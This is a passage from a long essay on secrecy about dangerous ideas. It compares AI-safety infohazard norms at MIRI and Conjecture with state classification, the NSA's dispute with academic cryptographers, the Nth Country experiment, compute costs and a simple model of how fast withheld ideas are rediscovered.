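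The lack of a record is easily overlooked and may be the most harmful difference. *A quick list of some problems in ai alignment as a field*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that for some areas of research nobody knows what MIRI tried, what failed or why, so nobody else can check the work or learn from the mistakes. The essay calls the secrecy understandable, and the loss it describes falls mainly on MIRI's allies. Historians can learn what a government knew from a classified memo once its release date arrives, but they have no such record of an idea that three people discussed aloud and agreed to drop.

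Under Obama's order, an agency may refuse to confirm or deny that it holds a document only if the document's existence is itself classified, so someone must have made that decision under the same rules. Conjecture's advice to steer conversations towards other work has no such limit.

### Jessica Taylor's account and the replies

In October 2021, about four years after she left MIRI, Taylor described working under such a norm in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*. CFAR, the Center for Applied Rationality, taught workshops on reasoning and shared much of MIRI's social circle. People who were there dispute parts of her account.

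Taylor recalled that researchers were not allowed to ask colleagues about their projects and had to take their work to an executive, who could put people with similar projects in touch. MIRI's leaders had come to expect human-level AI soon. When she disagreed, others tried hard to persuade her and told her that she was endangering the world by talking openly about AI, even in the abstract. One person in the community said she must think she was a better reasoner than Yudkowsky if she expected slower progress. Nobody pressed her to sign a nondisclosure agreement, but executives discouraged her from revealing things that might harm the image of MIRI and CFAR. She said that fear had largely kept her from writing about her experiences earlier.

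If that is right, the same small group was asking for silence about both dangerous ideas and embarrassing facts. American officials may not use secrecy about dangerous ideas to hide embarrassing facts. Taylor did not accuse MIRI of doing this here, but if it had, a researcher in her position would have had no rule to cite.

One of the fullest replies to Taylor came from a pseudonymous former colleague whose time at MIRI overlapped almost exactly with hers. The colleague agreed that MIRI had become somewhat more secretive and that its leaders had tried to persuade staff that advanced AI might be near, which seemed reasonable given what they believed. But the colleague thought the secrecy had less to do with those forecasts than with a race between DeepMind and OpenAI, in which any new advance would be used immediately. The colleague did not remember anyone forbidding staff to know, at least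 broadly, what others were working on, but acknowledged that this memory might be faulty. The colleague also admitted sometimes being coy about knowing any secrets, and hoped this had not added to Taylor's impression.

Soares wrote that Taylor was truthfully reporting her experiences as she recalled them, and that the colleague's account more or less matched his own recollection. He felt she had misunderstood him in several conversations. His main example was a plan for using advanced AI. He had offered it as his best current idea, without much confidence, and she had made it sound more settled. Yudkowsky rejected the remark about being a better reasoner than he was, and pointed out that he had written half a book against that way of thinking.

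Other readers defended the MIRI rule by pointing out that people in cleared government jobs accept the same restriction as normal. Taylor answered that the rule protected almost nothing, because it concealed only who was working on a secret project. MIRI could have let researchers say that they had a secret project without describing it. She seems to be right on this narrow point, unless the number of people doing secret work was itself sensitive.

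The disagreement about the rule itself is harder to resolve because two people who both appear honest remember it differently, and neither produced a written text. MIRI did not announce its policy until November 2018, more than a year after Taylor had left, so outsiders had no published version of whatever rule she worked under. An engineer and her manager who disagree about what nuclear regulations mean can at least consult the same text.

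With no tribunal to hear the dispute, readers judged it by voting. Taylor's December 2021 follow-up, *Occupational Infohazards*, records that her original post had more than 200 points before the blogger Scott Alexander posted a critical comment, mostly about other parts of her story. By the time of the follow-up, her post had fallen to 61 points and his comment had 382. Votes like these show which side readers found more persuasive, and many of the readers knew the people involved.

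### Whether informal secrecy is milder

Defenders of infohazard norms have a strong reply, which is that governments need procedures because they can put people in prison. Someone who discloses Restricted Data intending to injure the United States can get a life sentence, and the law applies even to people who never agreed to secrecy. A member of the AI safety community can resign and, contracts aside, publish within days. Taylor did something similar and was not imprisoned. After leaving, she published her forecasts about when AI would arrive and later described the institute's internal rules in public.

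In principle, too, nobody owes the world an account of every idea they decide not to publish. A researcher who withholds her own result is exercising the same liberty as a novelist who burns a manuscript. In that simple case the defenders are right, and the demand for law and appeal looks out of place.

Their answer is weaker when people apply the norm to someone else's ideas. Yudkowsky deleted a post by Roko in 2010, and people discouraged a blog post by Taylor in 2017. Their answer is also weaker when a group asks donors to fund work they cannot see.

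The penalties may also be harsher than they look. In a small field, a researcher's employer, funders and friends are often the same few dozen people, and someone who breaks the norm can lose all of them at once. Taylor wrote that many people around MIRI, herself included, spent most of their social lives inside the community. Prosecutors have to prove a charge in court, and most prison sentences have a fixed length, but Conjecture expected the damage to a leaker's reputation to be permanent. A well-known researcher with savings can withstand these losses more easily than a newcomer who needs a reference.

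So it is hard to defend the norm by calling it mild. It will not keep much secret unless the consequences of leaving and publishing are serious enough to keep people quiet, and people who face such consequences have a fair claim to know the charge and answer it before they are penalised.

### The Oppenheimer hearing

Procedure does not always protect people either. J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos that built the first atomic bombs, and then advised the government on nuclear policy. In December 1953 the Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the nuclear programme, suspended his clearance. The charges covered his past associations with communists and his opposition to building the hydrogen bomb rapidly. He could have resigned quietly, but he asked for a hearing.

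Oppenheimer formally had most of the protections called for in the argument for procedure. The commission gave him written charges. A board of three heard him, his lawyers and dozens of witnesses over about four weeks in April and May 1954, and a stenographer took down every word. But the two sides were badly matched. The commission's lawyer had read the FBI's files on Oppenheimer, while Oppenheimer's own lead lawyer had no clearance, could not see those files, and had to leave the room when classified matters came up. The FBI was also listening to Oppenheimer's conversations with his lawyers and passing reports to the commission.

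The board found Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. On 29 June the commissioners agreed by four to one, a day before the clearance would have expired anyway. Oppenheimer died in 1967. In December 2022 the Secretary of Energy, Jennifer Granholm, vacated the commissioners' decision, finding that the process had been flawed and had violated the commission's own regulations.

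The procedure clearly failed to protect Oppenheimer. The commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, was hostile to him, and the rules did not stop Strauss. But they did make the wrong visible. Granholm could find a violation because regulations governed the hearing, and historians could show how it had gone because the commission had published a transcript. A researcher whom colleagues quietly stop inviting to meetings gets no list of charges, and there is no decision that anyone could later overturn. Still, the correction in Oppenheimer's case came 68 years late and was useful mainly to historians.

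Oppenheimer's case also bears on the argument that infohazard norms carry only mild penalties. He never faced prison, but he lost access, influence and standing among people whose work had been the centre of his life, and few people since have thought that he got off lightly. An infohazard norm can impose much the same penalty.

### Written procedures for AI research

Some AI researchers have asked for rules of their own. In September 2020 Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, published "Needed: AI infohazard policy" on the Alignment Forum. She wanted guidelines on which results researchers should publish and what they should do with the rest, and thought it unreasonable to expect each person to work this out alone. She noted that organisations might already have policies, but that they did not share them. She called for a public debate that would end in a common policy. Her proposal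 would have met Thompson's test, since the community would have debated the rules publicly while keeping the ideas themselves secret.

The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include technology companies, universities and campaign groups, took a different approach in *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), which made six recommendations to researchers, research leaders, and conferences and journals. The Partnership wanted research leaders to consider harmful consequences early in a project, when changing course is still easy, and conferences to set up a separate review for papers that raise such concerns. These recommendations would make people think harder before they publish, but they offer little to a researcher who has already agreed to withhold something and wants to know who can release her from that agreement.

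Conferences have gone furthest in adopting this kind of review. In 2020, NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, began asking authors about the wider effects of their work. It also sends papers that raise ethical concerns to special reviewers. This gives authors a named process and a decision. But a conference can only decline a paper, and its author can still post it online the same day.

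Kosoy's common policy does not appear to have been adopted. The closest equivalent is Conjecture's 2022 policy, which covers a single company. It does fairly well against the executive order on scope, authority and access, but it sets no end date for secrecy, and members who want a project made public have no independent person to appeal to.

A private group could provide appeals and end dates without a statute. It could give each secret a term of two or three years, after which someone would have to justify renewing it, and it could ask an outsider with no stake in the project to hear appeals. The outsider would have to read the idea to judge it, and each extra reader makes a leak more likely, but by Conjecture's arithmetic the added risk is small. If each person is 99% likely to keep quiet, adding an eleventh person to a group of ten lowers the chance that the secret is kept from about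 90.4% to 89.5%.

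## The case that state secrecy is itself a poor model

Some critics think AI researchers should copy nothing from the government's system of secrecy, not even its better parts, such as appeals and end dates. They argue that secrecy, whether required by law or only by custom, protects mistakes and the people who made them. They cite decades of official complaints about the American system, and a dispute in the late 1970s that ended with university cryptographers letting the NSA read their papers before publication.

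### Bok and the Moynihan Commission

The philosopher Sissela Bok set out the ethical side of this view in *Secrets*, a book from the early 1980s. She did not think secrecy was wrong in itself. Lee's *Bok*, a short collection of quotations from the book, includes her claim that every lie needs a justification but some secrets do not. In her view, people need some control over what others know about them to make and carry out plans. Without it, she wrote in a passage Lee also quotes, they "could not remain either sane or free".

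She became suspicious of secrecy when it gave someone power over others. *To Tell Or Not to Tell*, a review of the book, says her theme is that secrecy is power and therefore needs careful control. She accepted that some state and military secrecy was unavoidable, but wanted constant public discussion of which kinds of information to withhold. According to Kirkus Reviews, she found that the government stifled far more information than national security could justify, though she also saw limits to the public's right to know.

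By Bok's standard, a researcher may keep her own idea secret without explaining why, but a group whose secrecy governs other people's work or money must justify its rules publicly. Conjecture's published policy partly meets this requirement, while unwritten norms fail it.

Congress later commissioned a study of government secrecy, chaired by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan. The Moynihan Commission's 1997 *Summary of Findings and Recommendations* described secrecy as a form of regulation in which the public cannot learn what the rules cover. About two million officials and another million people in industry could classify information. They took an estimated 3.6 million classification actions in 1995, just under 400,000 of them at the Top Secret level, which is for information whose release would do exceptionally grave damage to national security. In his *Chairman's Foreword*, Moynihan asked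 whether there could really have been so many such secrets in one year. The government also held more than 1.5 billion pages of records that were over 25 years old and still classified. The commission estimated that government and industry together spent more than $5.6 billion on protecting secrets in 1995.

*Rethinking Classification*, a chapter of the Moynihan Commission's report, traces much of the excess classification to routine. Over the previous six years, 94% of classification actions had been derivative, meaning that someone copied or paraphrased material already marked secret, or applied a classification guide. Most of these people had little or no formal training, and many did not realise that they were classifying anything. Nobody was likely to trace a needless classification back to them, so they had little reason to think hard before making one.

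Moynihan's main example of the damage done by secrecy was VENONA, an Army project that began breaking Soviet messages about espionage in the United States in 1946. The CIA did not learn of it until 1952. Historians have found no definite evidence that anyone told President Truman, who went on dismissing accusations against people whose cover names appeared in the messages. Soviet intelligence knew about the project from 1948, because an American cipher clerk had told them. The American public did not find out until 1995. Moynihan quoted two government historians who thought the secrecy "not illogical" during the Korean War, even though Moscow already knew. He thought the secrecy had left the country arguing about Soviet spies without the evidence.

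The commission's central proposal was a statute under which secrets would lapse after ten years unless an agency recertified them, and after thirty unless it could show that release would do harm. In testimony published by the National Security Archive (2016), the archive's director, Tom Blanton, told Congress that most of the commission's recommendations had never been carried out. The rules already in force were reasonable. President Clinton's 1995 order contained the rule about significant doubt that Obama's order kept, yet the commission still found officials classifying by rote. This is evidence against expecting written rules to cure the faults of infohazard norms.

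Recent figures suggest that the problem persists, although they measure it poorly. Price (2017), in *National Archives*, reported 39,240 original classification decisions in fiscal 2016 and 55.2 million derivative ones. Much of the increase from the 1995 total is probably due to email and changes in how agencies count. According to the Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025), 1,661 people had authority to make original decisions, down from nearly 60,000 in the early 1970s. The office's inspectors found errors in 34% of the 161 classified documents they examined, and faults in eight of nine classification guides. Most of the errors they described were in the labels, such as a missing list of sources, so the figure does not mean that a third of the documents should have been public. But the office's director told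 the President that overclassification was a longstanding problem. The Public Interest Declassification Board, an official advisory body, was still asking in its *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) for the release of interviews that the September 11 commission had conducted more than twenty years before.

Neither Bok nor Moynihan wanted to abolish secrecy. The commission credited it with protecting Allied codebreaking in the Second World War, and argued that a government with fewer secrets would guard them better. Mokrosinska's *State Secrecy and Democracy* defends secrecy more strongly, as a legitimate exercise of democratic authority rather than a suspension of it. It is also doubtful how much of the commission's evidence, which came from a government where three million employees could classify documents, applies to AI safety, where a company may have only thirty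 people. But people in both have an incentive to withhold too much, because they are penalized only for releasing too much.

### The NSA and the cryptographers

Cryptography is a closer parallel to AI research than most government secrets, because university researchers worked out the ideas independently. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published a way for two people who had never met to agree on a secret key over a line that others could overhear. The NSA accepted that they had used no classified material, but it regarded the technique as classified.

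In the summer of 1977, Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) to warn that papers at its planned symposium on codes might expose both the institute and the authors to prosecution under the Arms Export Control Act. Meyer worked for the NSA but gave only his home address. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, recounts that the institute held the symposium anyway, although faculty advisers presented some graduate students' papers so that their universities would stand behind them. The government took no action. Admiral Bobby Inman, then director of the NSA, denied that the agency had tried to suppress research, and a Senate committee found that Meyer had acted on his own initiative.

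To avoid a conflict, Hellman had earlier asked the NSA which topics he should leave alone, but its staff would not tell him. After the letter, he consulted Stanford's lawyers, and the presentation then went ahead, according to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996).

The government had stronger legal authority when researchers applied for patents. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office can order an inventor to keep an invention secret if a defence agency requests it. George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin in Milwaukee, had invented an encryption device, and a foundation affiliated with the university applied for a patent in October 1977. Six months later, the Patent Office wrote to Davida that he would face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison if he disclosed the principles of his device to anyone except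 federal agents. The letter gave no reason or end date and did not mention any way to appeal.

Carl Nicolai, one of three engineers in Seattle who planned to sell a cheap voice scrambler, received a similar order. Schneier on Security's *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021) quotes an internal account showing that the agency's staff disagreed about classifying the invention. The research directorate and the directorate responsible for protecting American communications opposed classification. Howard Rosenblum, a deputy director, wrote that so many similar systems were already public that it was "too late to try to close the door". The Operations directorate, which intercepted foreign communications, supported classification.

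This disagreement is good evidence for the critics. The people who protected American codes saw no danger in Nicolai's scrambler, and the pressure came from people whose own work would get harder if more of the world's conversations were scrambled. They may well have been right about the harm to intelligence gathering, but Nicolai had no way of knowing that half the agency agreed with him.

Both inventors protested, and newspapers took up their cases. The Patent Office withdrew Davida's order in June 1978 and Nicolai's that October. Most inventors in their position attracted less attention. According to a 1980 report to the U.S. Congress, between 4,100 and 5,100 secrecy orders were in force for most of the previous two decades. An emergency provision that Congress had meant as a stopgap allowed such orders to continue without review for 27 years, until March 1979.

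Inman then tried persuasion. In January 1979 he gave a public speech, which was rare for an NSA director. He argued that unrestricted publication on codes could harm national security and asked researchers to discuss limits with the agency.

He had serious reasons. Published research might give foreign governments ciphers that the NSA could not break, or alert them to weaknesses in the ciphers they already used. Intelligence sources of this kind can be lost quickly, as happened with VENONA when the Soviets changed their codes soon after their spies reported on it. American codes were vulnerable too, because they stay in service so long. In 1982, according to Wallerstein, the agency was working on equipment meant to last until 2030, while some machines still in use dated from soon after the Second World War.

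The agency could not easily explain any of this to the people it was asking to keep quiet. Telling Hellman which topics worried it would have shown foreign governments where to look, a clear case of what Bostrom calls an attention hazard. The agency did support some civilian cryptography, and had helped to develop the Data Encryption Standard, a cipher for general use. But its critics thought it defined security too narrowly. In a 1981 study for the NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, the researchers argued that the growing vulnerability of civilian communications might itself threaten the nation. Wallerstein similarly argued that businesses would need strong encryption to stop foreign agents from tampering with financial data, and that too much secrecy would make it harder to get.

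The NSA also had some influence over research money. From 1977 the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much American university research, sent the NSA cryptography proposals for comment, but refused to accept advice against a project unless the NSA gave reasons. In the summer of 1980 Inman wrote that publishing the likely results of two proposals, from Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, would seriously harm national security. Adleman and Rivest were two of the inventors of RSA, the best-known public-key cipher. Inman suggested that the NSA might fund the work itself. Landau, in *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency*, compared the episode with the physicists' loss of freedom at Los Alamos.

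The NSF funded both men. Adleman's grant required him to tell the foundation about any result that might need classifying and to withhold it for up to 60 days while officials reviewed it. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Rivest's employer, objected to the same terms and negotiated new ones. It thought the original terms were unnecessary because it already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to other experts for comment.

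### The voluntary review of 1981

By then the Public Cryptography Study Group was looking for a general settlement. The American Council on Education, which represents universities, had set up the nine-member group in 1980 with NSF money. It included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. The group considered making prepublication review compulsory but decided against it, because none of its members had sought a clearance, so they could not judge how much secrecy was necessary, and because they thought researchers would cooperate more readily with a voluntary plan. They accepted the need for some restraint only as a working hypothesis.

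Under the plan they recommended, the NSA would invite authors to send it their manuscripts when submitting them to a journal. The agency would return them promptly and explain, as far as it could, any changes, deletions or delays it wanted. An author who disagreed could go to a five-member committee, with two members chosen by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser. Authors and journals could ignore the procedure, including the committee's advice.

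Davida, who had the most direct experience of the alternative, was the only member to dissent. In a minority report, he argued against any restraint. He doubted that anyone could separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to working systems. He also feared that a voluntary scheme would be a first step towards a compulsory one, and that the NSA would cite the group's report as proof that controls were necessary.

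About 46 papers had gone through the procedure by 1982. The NSA thought that two of them had implications for national security, and it settled both cases to everyone's satisfaction. Wallerstein did not report what changes the agency asked for. The NSA seems to have used its position sparingly, but these numbers do not show whether the review was worth having. An author with an alarming result could have chosen not to submit it. If nobody did this, the low count may mean that cryptography papers were seldom dangerous.

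The NSA itself was not entirely satisfied. It disliked the precedent, and it worried that because a journal and the agency would be reading each paper at the same time, a "blockbuster" paper might be published before anyone could stop it. It expected this risk to grow as businesses drew more researchers into the field.

The voluntary scheme probably faded because the field outgrew it. Wallerstein noted that it suited a field of a few dozen researchers, most of them colleagues, who published fewer than 100 papers a year. Commercial demand for encryption soon made the field much larger. Foreign researchers had no reason to send their drafts to an American agency, and American researchers gained little by doing so. Davida's fear of compulsion did not come true, at least for academic papers, because the scheme declined before the government had replaced it with anything stricter.

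The scheme falls between the state's system and the AI safety community's. Authors complied voluntarily, as they do under most infohazard norms, and no one could punish them for publishing against advice. But the reviewer was a state agency that had information it could not share with them and an interest in other people's ciphers staying weak. Breit's wartime committee had also depended on trust, but its reviewers were physicists judging other physicists' papers.

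An AI company that reviews its own researchers' work in some ways resembles the NSA. It knows more than outsiders about what its systems can do, and it has to consider its rivals and its reputation. The cryptographers could publish without the NSA's permission and could appeal to people outside the agency. An AI researcher whose employer refuses permission to publish usually can't do either.

### Openness in AI research

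AI also had a custom of publishing freely, which some pioneers of machine learning had deliberately established. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, described the uproar when OpenAI departed from this custom (CNAS 2019). In February 2019 the company announced GPT-2, a language model that could write a plausible news article from a two-sentence prompt, but withheld the full version for fear of misuse. It released larger versions in stages and the complete model that November.

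Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are among the best-known defenders of openness. They write mainly about models whose inner workings anyone can inspect and adapt, and less about unpublished ideas. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) wrote in May that panic over the open release of large models was unwarranted, although people should be cautious and keep re-evaluating the risks. They thought openness would let universities, startups and hobbyists help build and understand AI, and did not want big technology companies' incentives to set its direction. Princeton Engineering's *For AI, secrecy often doesn't improve security* summarises an article they published in *Science* that October with colleagues from several universities. They concluded that limiting access would probably do more harm than good, partly because engineers could no longer improve the models or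 adapt them to new uses.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* recommends dealing with catastrophic risks through resilience, which means strengthening society's defences so that it can withstand misuse and accidents. It warns that drastic measures designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turned out to be an ordinary technology. The institute's follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, argues that nonproliferation, the attempt to keep dangerous AI out of the wrong hands, is brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint, whereas resilience spreads defences across society.

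This criticism of state secrecy was aimed at government policy, but AI safety's infohazard norms have the same weakness, since one researcher who publishes an idea reveals what all the others withheld. Money spent on defences, by contrast, still does some good after the secret is out. Corporate power also raises a worry close to Bok's, since the people who decide which AI ideas are too dangerous to share may benefit from being the only ones who have them.

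Supporters of withholding reply that cryptography was an unusually good case for openness. Cryptographers had long accepted Kerckhoffs's principle, that a cipher should stay secure even when an enemy knows everything about it except the key. Publishing a good cipher therefore did little harm to its honest users, and it invited experts to find the flaws before criminals did. It mainly hurt people who wanted to read other people's messages. A faster way to train neural networks, by contrast, helps anyone with enough computers, including careless developers, and provides no defence against what they build.

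The difference is real, but it does not apply to all AI research. A paper on how to detect a deceptive model, or on a flaw that lets users bypass a model's safeguards, is fairly similar to a paper on a weak cipher, because developers can use it to fix their systems. The difference was also much less obvious in 1977, when the best-informed experts in the country thought publication dangerous. AI researchers who call their own field an exception should expect people to ask for evidence. However, nobody outside the intelligence agencies knows how much foreign intelligence the United States lost because of published cryptography, so the claim that openness did little harm rests on incomplete information.

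Several writers on AI risk have looked for a middle way. Bostrom concluded in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* that the short-term effects of more openness were mostly good in expectation. A post on the Future of Life Institute's website rejected both complete secrecy and complete openness. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes releasing models in tiers, with more openness for those that have proved safe in testing. Models have become far more capable since Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2024, so the regular re-evaluation they asked for may now support tiered release for some systems. Tiers would be harder to apply to an idea for a new training method, because somebody would have to build a system with it before anyone could test its safety.

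## Whether dangerous ideas can be contained without control of materials

Secrecy was never the only barrier to building an atomic bomb. A government that learns how a bomb works still needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and producing either takes industrial plants that are expensive to build and hard to hide. Most of those who obtained a leaked design would therefore still be years away from a weapon. Using AI ideas takes computing power, which provides a similar barrier, but a lower one that is falling. The protection gained by withholding an AI idea therefore depends much more on how long it takes someone else to think of it.

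### The cost of making a bomb

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, cost about $1.89 billion up to the end of 1945. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* lists $1.19 billion for Oak Ridge in Tennessee, which enriched uranium, and $390 million for Hanford in Washington State, which made plutonium. Together the two sites accounted for about 84% of the total, while Los Alamos, where physicists designed the bombs, accounted for about 4%. The Oak Ridge figure includes a research laboratory and general running costs, but without them the enrichment plants and Hanford still come to about 74%. The K-25 enrichment plant alone cost nearly seven times as much as Los Alamos.

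The historian Alex Wellerstein (2013), in *The price of the Manhattan Project*, suggested from these figures that the bomb was more an industrial project than a scientific one. He thought this explained Germany's failure to build a bomb better than any mistake in German physics, since Germany never came close to industrial production. He also noted that physicists around the world knew much of the basic science before 1945. The official American account could discuss the physics fairly freely but left out the chemistry, metallurgy and engineering of the plants. So secrecy and the material barrier reinforced each other, because some of the best-kept secrets were about how to make the material.

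### The Nth Country Experiment

In May 1964 the Livermore laboratory in California, which designed nuclear weapons, began testing how well secrecy protected the design of a bomb. It asked young physicists who knew nothing about weapons work to design one from published sources. American analysts were then worrying about which countries would get the bomb next, and called the unknown one the "Nth country".

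David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had recently finished their doctorates, started the work part-time. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. They could request unclassified computing and technical help and read anything unclassified, which by then included a large literature on explosives, shock waves, nuclear physics and reactors. They had to put their questions to the laboratory's experts in writing so that the experts' reactions couldn't give away an answer. *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967) reports that Selden once heard a colleague in the next office say "detonation" while drawing on a blackboard, and left the area.

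The physicists chose a plutonium implosion bomb, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium until it can sustain a chain reaction. They thought a uranium gun bomb, which fires one piece of uranium into another, would have taken much less time, but implosion was more interesting and left more room for development. They submitted their final design in December 1966, after about two and a half years but only three person-years of work. Frank, the weapons designer who coordinated their questions and edited the report, eventually told them the bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as the one at Hiroshima (National Security Archive, 2025).

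Nobody built the bomb, so the conclusion that it would have worked rests on expert judgement. The Nuclear Museum says some experts doubted the designers' confidence, although redactions hide most of what the laboratory's two official critics wrote. One legible criticism is that a real government might have preferred quick results to a scientifically appealing problem. Frank also doubted that just any three physicists could have done it, since these three were in the top quarter of American physics doctorates. They also had a large advantage over the wartime scientists at Los Alamos because they knew a bomb could be built. That knowledge is a good example of what Bostrom calls an idea hazard.

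The report also estimated what the Nth country would spend on plutonium. A 200-megawatt reactor and its processing plants would cost about $60 million to build, in the prices of the time, and about $10 million a year to run, with a staff of several hundred. Three person-years of physicists' salaries would be trivial by comparison. The experiment suggests that secrecy about the basic design of a fission bomb gave only a few years' protection against a capable team, and that getting the plutonium was the harder task.

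The physicists' design was still Restricted Data. When the Energy Department later released parts of the report, it even removed the list of published works the physicists had used. Anyone could read those works, but a bomb-maker could have learned from the list which ones mattered.

### Computing power as a barrier

Computer code has no equivalent of plutonium, because anyone who obtains a program can immediately make copies that work as well as the original. The same is true of a trained AI model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. An idea is even easier to pass on, because a person can carry it from one employer to another without taking a file. But someone who hears about a better way to train a model still needs computers to use it, and these are extremely expensive at the leading edge of the field. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a listing from a research group that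 tracks AI trends, reports that the AI company Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

Few organisations can afford the largest AI data centres, and even large countries can fall behind. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's AI data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest. If a training method is useful only at the largest scale, the cost of computing limits who can use it, perhaps as much as the cost of a plutonium plant limits who can make plutonium.

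Once a company has trained a model, however, the cost of using a model of the same ability falls quickly. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, calculated that the lowest cost at which AI could reach a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a set of doctoral-level science questions cost about 30 cents a question, and less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents. At the average rate, a job that costs $1 million today would cost about $77,000 in a year and under $6,000 in two.

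That projection is rough, because the fall in cost slows with time. According to Roodman and Bye, the cost of a new level of performance initially falls 75-fold a year, but two years later it is falling less than fivefold a year. The rate also depends on the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier work in which the annual fall was about 24-fold on one set of mathematics problems and about threefold on another. Test scores are also an imperfect guide to useful work. But even a threefold annual fall would soon make most abilities affordable to far more people. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that the best freely downloadable models that can run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the leading models.

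These figures cover the cost of running models, so they do not show that training a leading model from scratch has become cheap. Computing power therefore still limits who can develop a new ability, but it only briefly limits who can use one. Uranium enrichment differs in that building a plant in 1945 did not make the next country's plant 13 times cheaper a year later.

Some AI ideas also make control of chips less effective. If a laboratory discovers how to train a model with half the computing power, everyone who learns the method needs half as many chips. The nearest nuclear equivalent is a cheaper way to enrich uranium, and American rules treat such methods as secret by default. Conjecture's list of hazardous information consists largely of ideas like this, and the case for secrecy is probably strongest for them.

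### How long withholding delays an idea

A simple model can estimate what withholding achieves. Suppose *n* groups outside the one that made a discovery could each make it too, and each has a constant rate *r* of doing so per year. If they work independently, their rates add up, so the expected time until one of them succeeds is

1/(*nr*).

If *r* is 0.1, a single group would take ten years on average to find the idea. With three groups, the first would find it in 3.3 years on average, and with fifty, in 73 days. The chance that none of *n* groups has found the idea after *t* years is e⁻ⁿʳᵗ, so after one year it is 74% with three groups and less than 1% with fifty.

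The idea can also leak. If *m* people know it and each leaks it at a rate of *l* per year, the expected delay becomes

1/(*nr* + *ml*).

Suppose ten people know the idea and each has a leak rate of 0.02, or about a 2% chance of leaking it in a year. The table shows the effect, with *r* still at 0.1.

| Outside groups | Expected delay without leaks | Expected delay with leaks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years | 3.3 years |
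| 3 | 3.3 years | 2 years |
| 10 | 1 year | 10 months |
| 50 | 73 days | 70 days |

Strict access lists like Conjecture's are most useful when few outsiders could come up with the idea themselves, because even perfect secrecy gains only three days when there are fifty capable rivals.

The assumption that the groups work independently is as doubtful here as in the unilateralist's curse, and it can make the estimated delay too short or too long. Fifty groups that think exactly alike count as one, so the expected delay is ten years rather than 73 days. But the group that made the discovery has usually read the same papers as its rivals, so its success suggests that the problem has become easier for everybody. In that case, the rivals will probably make the discovery sooner than their past failures imply.

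A researcher can only estimate *r* for an idea that nobody else has had, based on how surprising the idea was, how many people work on related problems and whether a new tool made it possible. These estimates are often skewed because people tend to overrate the originality of their own ideas. The formula is most useful for comparing cases, since doubling the number of capable groups halves the expected delay whatever *r* is.

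### Britain's secret public-key cryptography

The best-documented case of a withheld idea that others rediscovered comes from GCHQ, the British agency that makes and breaks codes. In 1970 one of its staff, James Ellis, proved in a secret paper that two people could in principle communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. Almost everyone in the field had assumed this was impossible. Ellis had no practical method for doing it.

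Clifford Cocks, a mathematician who had just joined the agency, heard about the problem from a colleague in 1973 and quickly found a solution. His solution was essentially RSA, which Rivest, Adleman and their colleague Adi Shamir made public in 1977. In 1974 Cocks's colleague Malcolm Williamson found a method much like the one Diffie and Hellman published in 1976. GCHQ did not publicly acknowledge any of this until December 1997.

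GCHQ kept its secret for 27 years, but the idea itself stayed out of public view for only about six, Cocks's cipher for about four, and Williamson's method for about two. Leaks played no known part, so in the model's terms almost all the risk came from rediscovery. Ralph Merkle, a student at Berkeley, worked out a related scheme as early as 1974 but struggled to get it published.

The six-year delay is roughly what the model predicts for two groups with an *r* of 0.08, but one case cannot confirm the model. Even if the average wait for such an idea were 20 years, about one wait in four would end within six. The case is better evidence about idea hazards, because Cocks solved the problem soon after hearing that a solution ought to exist, while outsiders had to think of the question first. If GCHQ had announced only that such ciphers were possible, it would probably have lost much of its lead.

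### Two refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

A more recent case, from theoretical computer science, involved a much shorter gap. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a set of logical conditions, each involving at most three yes-or-no variables, can all be true at once. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was that any method of solving 3-SAT needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of variables. Computer scientists had used the hypothesis for more than 20 years to argue that many other problems are hard.

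On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Anthropic published its own refutation, "A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT", and wrote that an internal model had found the core algorithm on 16 October without human input. Samoilova (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Models Simultaneously Refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis*, reported in the Russian science magazine N + 1 on 27 October that the companies had reached the result independently. If Anthropic's model was first, Anthropic could have kept the result secret for at most ten days before OpenAI announced it.

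Neither company appears to have delayed its refutation on security grounds. OpenAI did plan its release carefully, but to help researchers understand the result. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes asking outside experts to organise groups to study its new discoveries and to advise on how to release them. The articles appeared within eleven days of the date Anthropic gave, which leaves little time for a long security review.

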